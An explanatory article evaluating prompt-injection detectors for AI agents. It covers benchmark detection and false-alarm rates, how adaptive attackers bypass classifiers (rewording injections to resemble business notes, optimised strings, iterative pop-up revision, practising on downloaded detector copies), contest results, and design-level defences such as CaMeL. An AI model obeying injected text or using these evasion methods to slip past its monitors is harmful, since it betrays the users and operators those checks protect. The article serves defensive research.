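Some BIPIA attacks contain instructions for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these at a 1% false-positive rate. Of the other approaches Liu compared on these attacks, the first Prompt Guard caught the most, at 39%, and none of the rest caught more than 20%.

The detectors missed different kinds of attacks. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change how the model answers the user, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. The Qwen judge missed almost all of the attacks that change the answer, but caught 61% of that code group.

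Whether an injected request for a harmless, unrelated task matters depends on the agent. It may only waste time in a calendar assistant, but in a customer-service agent it could replace the answer to a customer's question. Every attack in Liu's AgentDojo test is meant to trigger a consequential action, so a detector can do well on that test and still let an outsider change what the agent tells the user.

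### A different verdict on PIGuard

In November 2025, the AI company mozilla.ai published *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which compared open-source detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables. PIGuard caught 96% of the injected emails and 94% of the injected tables. The company concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection and let harmless prompts through. Washington University in St. Louis, where PIGuard was partly developed, reported in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* that the detector had ranked first in the comparison.

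Liu also found that PIGuard catches about 95% of injections in BIPIA. The two studies disagree about what that result implies for an agent.

The harmless texts in mozilla.ai's comparison were 11,248 prompts from WildGuardMix, a separate collection. The test included no harmless emails or tables, so it could not measure how often PIGuard would wrongly flag one. A detector could also have done well by flagging every email or table as an injection, the kind of shortcut Fomin warns about.

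The comparison also ranked detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection)

Precision depends on the share of texts that contain injections, which was about half in the email test and two-thirds in the table test. A detector that flagged every text in the table test would have had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with PIGuard's 0.91.

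The reported figures imply that PIGuard flagged about 26% of the harmless prompts. In the email test, it caught roughly 10,800 of 11,250 injected emails, and 79% of its alarms were correct, so it raised about 2,870 false alarms. If one text in 10,000 contained an injection, about one alarm in 2,700 would be correct at the same error rates.

PIGuard also had an advantage over most of its competitors because its developers had trained it on BIPIA inputs. The company said that none of the detectors had been built specifically for the test. According to its documentation page, *PIGuard*, the classifier is meant for "prompt-only text" from a user, which doesn't include a record returned by a calendar.

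Detector rankings differed between emails and tables in this comparison. The Sentinel detector had an F1 score of 0.87 on emails, slightly above PIGuard's 0.86, but only 0.03 on tables. PIGuard was the only detector that did well on both, so it was a reasonable choice for a team whose inputs look like BIPIA's. Liu's results are a better guide for an agent that reads structured records.

### From a benchmark to a deployed agent

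Liu's rates will not apply exactly to a real agent. The tools in AgentDojo and τ-bench return fairly short, tidy records from invented databases, while real tools also return web pages and long documents. Liu chose the injection point in τ-bench, and placing the attacks in product reviews instead might have favoured other detectors. The study also did not test commercial services such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields.

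All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be against an attacker who adapts to the detector. Such an attacker would not change the false-positive rates, which depend only on harmless text.

Liu is the study's only author and used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. The code is public, so others can check the labels and repeat the measurements.

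A more direct problem for anyone planning a deployment is that Liu chose each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on the same harmless outputs used to measure detection. This favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges. A deployed system has to fix its threshold before it sees the outputs it will screen. *PVDetector* (2026), which introduces another detector, comes closer to this by setting the threshold on 100 harmless queries and testing on the rest. But a 1% limit allows only one false alarm in 100 queries, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

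A team that already runs an agent can collect far more harmless text from its own logs. If injections are rare, nearly every logged output is harmless, so a person needs to read only the outputs the detector flags. The team can set the threshold on one month's logs, check it on the next month's, and count how many tasks the false alarms would have stopped.

The team needs large logs to show that a detector's false-positive rate is very low. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless outputs, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, which is compatible with a rate of nearly 0.9%, and it flagged 0.7% on τ-bench. A team would need about 30,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms to show that a detector raises at most one per 10,000.

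## Bypass rates against attackers who adapt

If a detector flags the outsider's invitation, the outsider can reword it and try again. Several studies have measured how often that works.

### Why a static test gives an upper bound

Let *d*(*x*) be the probability that a detector flags an injected text *x*. A static test reports the average of *d* over a fixed set *S*. An adaptive attacker can choose from a larger set *T*, which includes *S* because anyone can reuse a published attack, and wants the text with the lowest *d*:

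min over *T* of *d*(*x*) ≤ min over *S* of *d*(*x*) ≤ average over *S* of *d*(*x*)

A static detection rate is therefore an upper bound on the detection rate against an attacker who finds the best text. If the static rate is 95%, the rate against that attacker could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

Real attackers may not find the best text, so a failed search is weak evidence of security, as in the Gemini study. The bound also applies only to the detector, not to the whole system's attack success rate.

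### What 50 attempts are worth

If a detector catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 50 attempts, that chance is 92%, and it is still 39% if the detector catches 99% of attempts.

Rewordings of one attack idea are not independent attempts. Suppose a detector catches every wording of 95% of ideas and misses every wording of the other 5%. An attacker who tries fifty wordings of one idea then has a 5% chance of success, the same as with a single attempt. Trying five wordings of each of ten ideas raises the chance to 40%. Real detectors probably fall between this case and full independence. The PIPETTE study found that automated tools can produce thousands of successful attacks from a few strategies, so a large set of attacks may contain far fewer independent attempts.

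Attackers are more likely to bypass a detector if they can learn from each attempt. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of passing, and feedback from each attempt raises the chance for the next by one percentage point. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43%, compared with 10% if the attacker learns nothing.

Many attackers get only one try and no feedback. Someone who hides a request in a web page usually can't tell whether a detector flagged it or an agent ignored it. The single-attempt bypass rate is the relevant one for such an attacker. Sending the same text to 1,000 organisations that use the same detector is also close to a single attempt, although a text that passes will reach all of them.

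Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are free to download, so an attacker can test wordings on a private copy before attacking a particular target, without exposing the failed attempts to that target.

### Attackers who know the model weights

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, including their weights. They tested eight defences one at a time on 100 cases from InjecAgent. The agents used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

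The study measured the detectors on their own as well as the whole system. ProtectAI's classifier caught 61% of the original attacks. After adaptation, it caught 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. An LLM judge built on the agent's own model caught 34% of the original attacks with Vicuna and 72% with Llama, but almost none after adaptation. More than half of the adapted attacks succeeded against each defence. With no defence, the Llama agent followed only 9% of the original attacks, so adaptation made the attacks more effective against the agent as well as the detector.

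These attacks mostly used machine-optimised strings, so they are weak evidence about rewording. A filter that flags improbable text caught 65% of such strings when the attacker had not prepared for it, but only about 1% when the attacker switched to a method that produces more readable text. Zhan and colleagues did not measure false alarms or test combined defences. Attackers also rarely have the weights of a commercial agent.

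### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues), a broader test that produced fluent text. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including four detectors that screen text. A language model proposed injected texts, received feedback on each one, and tried again up to 800 times per case. The feedback included the agent's response and the detector's verdict and confidence score, but the attacker did not need the model weights.

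The test used 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and office environments. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal with the defence running, so the test measured the agent and defence together. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Attack success, static | Attack success, adaptive | Median attempts to first success |
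|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor did little to stop either static or adaptive attacks. PIGuard stopped every static attack and was the most resistant to adaptive ones, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it as without a defence. Nasr and colleagues cite these completion rates as evidence that detectors raise more false alarms than other defences do, but the table does not give false-positive rates, and a task can fail for other reasons. Nasr and colleagues also doubt that the detectors would remain as resistant at a threshold that most operators could accept.

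The results also depend on the agent. With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The median number of attempts covers only the cases where the attacker eventually succeeded, so it understates the effort needed against a more resistant system.

According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors failed because many of the successful texts resembled ordinary business notes, for example about a company procedure, and did not seem harmful or openly contradict the user. A detector that flagged them would also flag many genuine notes. Meta narrowed what Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect because of the same problem.

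The study also attacked DataSentinel and MELON, which do not classify text by its appearance. In the DataSentinel test, which involved no tools, the attacker tried to make a model assigned to judge sentiment detect spam instead, or the reverse. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker did. MELON compares tool calls, so its failure shows that a check on actions is also vulnerable if the attacker's text can influence the comparison.

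More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking AgentDojo agents. Together they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the automated search had attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. When the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of individual submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard running and 9.3% without it. A detector is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practised.

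### LLMail-Inject and stacked detectors

A contest led by Microsoft researchers better measures how much work a detector creates for an attacker. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get an email assistant to send a message the user had not requested. They knew which defences were running and how each worked, and they learned which stages of each attempt had succeeded. They could not see the assistant's replies or the exact name of its email tool. The contest tested whole systems, since an email had to reach the assistant, avoid detection and produce the right tool call.

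The organisers counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded, which depends less on how often each team tried. The first column of numbers below is for GPT-4o-mini at a level where teams had to steal a figure from another email. The second averages over all levels and both contest models, and includes only teams that succeeded. The third comes from a later test on the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool.

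| Detector | Teams that succeeded | Mean attempts before first success | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All defences together | 16.6% | – | 99.8% |

TaskTracker checks for changes in a model's internal activations after it reads outside text. The combined defence in the contest also included spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it as data.

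An LLM judge that detected 99.4% of working attacks in the later test still failed to stop nearly a third of the teams. The detection rate is a share of emails, while the second figure is a share of teams, which could keep trying. A few persistent teams heavily skew the mean of 506 attempts, which has a standard deviation of 948.

Avoiding detection made the attacks less effective. In the contest's first phase, the assistant called the email tool in response to about 19% of the detected emails but only 4% of the undetected ones. About 21,400 detected emails and 3,000 undetected ones produced a fully correct tool call, so the detectors stopped roughly seven-eighths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Fewer than 1% of all submissions achieved their goal.

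Abdelnabi and colleagues then ran a second phase with stronger defences, including a filter that blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so it is unclear which change mattered.

These results seem to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that combining detectors does not solve the problem. They report that their attacks got past combined detectors, but give no success rate for any combination. Their attacker also had more help, including detector scores and a program that could make hundreds of attempts. Combined detectors that stop people with limited feedback may still fail against an automated attacker that can see how close each attempt came.

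Stacking detectors also increases false alarms. During the contest, the organisers set each classifier's threshold to keep its false-positive rate below 5%. Three detectors at that limit could together flag up to 15% of harmless emails. The later test used stricter thresholds and produced no false alarms on synthetic emails, but these may be easier to classify than real ones.

### More attempts and stronger attackers

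Two studies from November 2026 tested newer systems. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models with Google's other defences switched off. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 cooperating AI agents tried to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's task. The requested action was usually harmless, so the model could not resist just by recognising a malicious goal.

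Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and the full 320 in 66%. If attempts were independent and scenarios equally difficult, 87% resistance after 150 attempts would imply about 74% after 320. The lower result suggests the attackers learned from their failures, although with 100 scenarios the gap could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 320 attempts in only 10% of scenarios, and the three open-weight models in 1%.

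The strength of the attacking model also mattered. Argon was the attacker in all of those results, but when the researchers used any of three weaker Gemini models instead, Argon as the target withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. Kurakin and colleagues observed that Argon was better at rewording injections to avoid suspicion, among other advantages. A measured resistance rate can therefore become outdated when attackers get a better model, even if the defence stays the same.

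One small test in the study covered a whole system. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service with the company's other defences running, and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. They did not run the same test without those defences, so the result does not show how much protection the defences added.

The second study, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that use websites by looking at screenshots. It placed ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, on copies of real sites. Each pop-up's button led to a harmful page or download, but the screenshot did not show the address. The attacker could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds.

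The adaptive attacks succeeded in 92% of runs on average, across 21 pairings of a defence with one of two types of agent. Adaptation explains only part of this result, because the fixed pop-ups already succeeded at least 87% of the time against most of the defences. Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. The success rate against it rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields, and from 24.3% to 78.3% for agents that saw only the screenshot. The agents all used the same 8-billion-parameter model, so larger models might resist better. But pop-ups developed against that model also worked on two others in 84–95% of runs, which suggests that attackers can develop pop-ups on one model and use them against another.

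Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector's false-positive rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. These results are direct evidence for Nasr and colleagues' explanation.

### A way to raise costs or a security boundary

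One reasonable reading of these results is that detectors are worth having because they stop low-effort attacks and make the others take more work. The best support for this comes from LLMail-Inject, where detectors blocked most of the emails that would have worked and the LLM judge multiplied the number of attempts that successful teams needed. Most attackers also have less information than the contestants did and less patience than the most persistent teams.

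The second reading is that nobody should rely on a detector to prevent an action whose consequences they could not accept. An attacker can easily automate five hundred attempts, and a single success can be enough to leak a document. The two readings are compatible, because a detector may be adequate for an assistant that only summarises newsletters, while an agent that can send money or share files needs a limit that still holds when the detector fails.

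Researchers at the companies that build these systems mostly combine the two. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that Microsoft's own text classifier was the weakest of the contest's detectors, and recommend checks on whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the action. Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on the model's training alone. These are research conclusions and don't commit any company to a particular design.

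The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published similar advice in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, because language models do not separate data from instructions. He warns against filters for known phrases and against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

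David C recommends putting most effort into safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't rely on a language model. One simple rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the outsider's invitation, the agent could not share the budget document, because the outsider has no right to share it. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from moving the meeting if the outsider has no right to change the user's calendar.

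He also advises operators to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. Each email the detector flags is a chance to notice the attacker before an attack gets through, a benefit the bypass rate doesn't measure. This doesn't help against someone who practised on a private copy of the detector.

### CaMeL: limiting the agent without recognising the injection

In its advice, the NCSC cites CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, as an early example of preventing injections through design. In the meeting example, CaMeL would work roughly as follows.

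1. A language model turns the user's request into a plan, written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The plan is to find Thursday's project meeting and change its time to Friday morning.
2. The program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
3. Before each tool call, the program checks whether its rules allow data from that source to be used in that way.

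The model writes the plan before the event record is read, so the outsider's request cannot add a step that shares the budget document. Rewording the request makes no difference, because no component has to recognise it as an injection. The third step covers cases where the plan already includes a risky call. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, a rule could forbid payments to an account number that came from an outsider's email.

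Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their automated tests because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent can do. An agent cannot plan its steps in advance if the user asks it to do whatever the organiser needs before Friday. CaMeL also would not stop the outsider from putting a false agenda in a description that the user asks the agent to summarise.

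The rules can also have gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines the design for use in companies, points out that even restricted Python has features, such as variables whose type can change, that make a program's behaviour hard to analyse before it runs. This prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such designs on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads, because an attacker may be able to influence that step.
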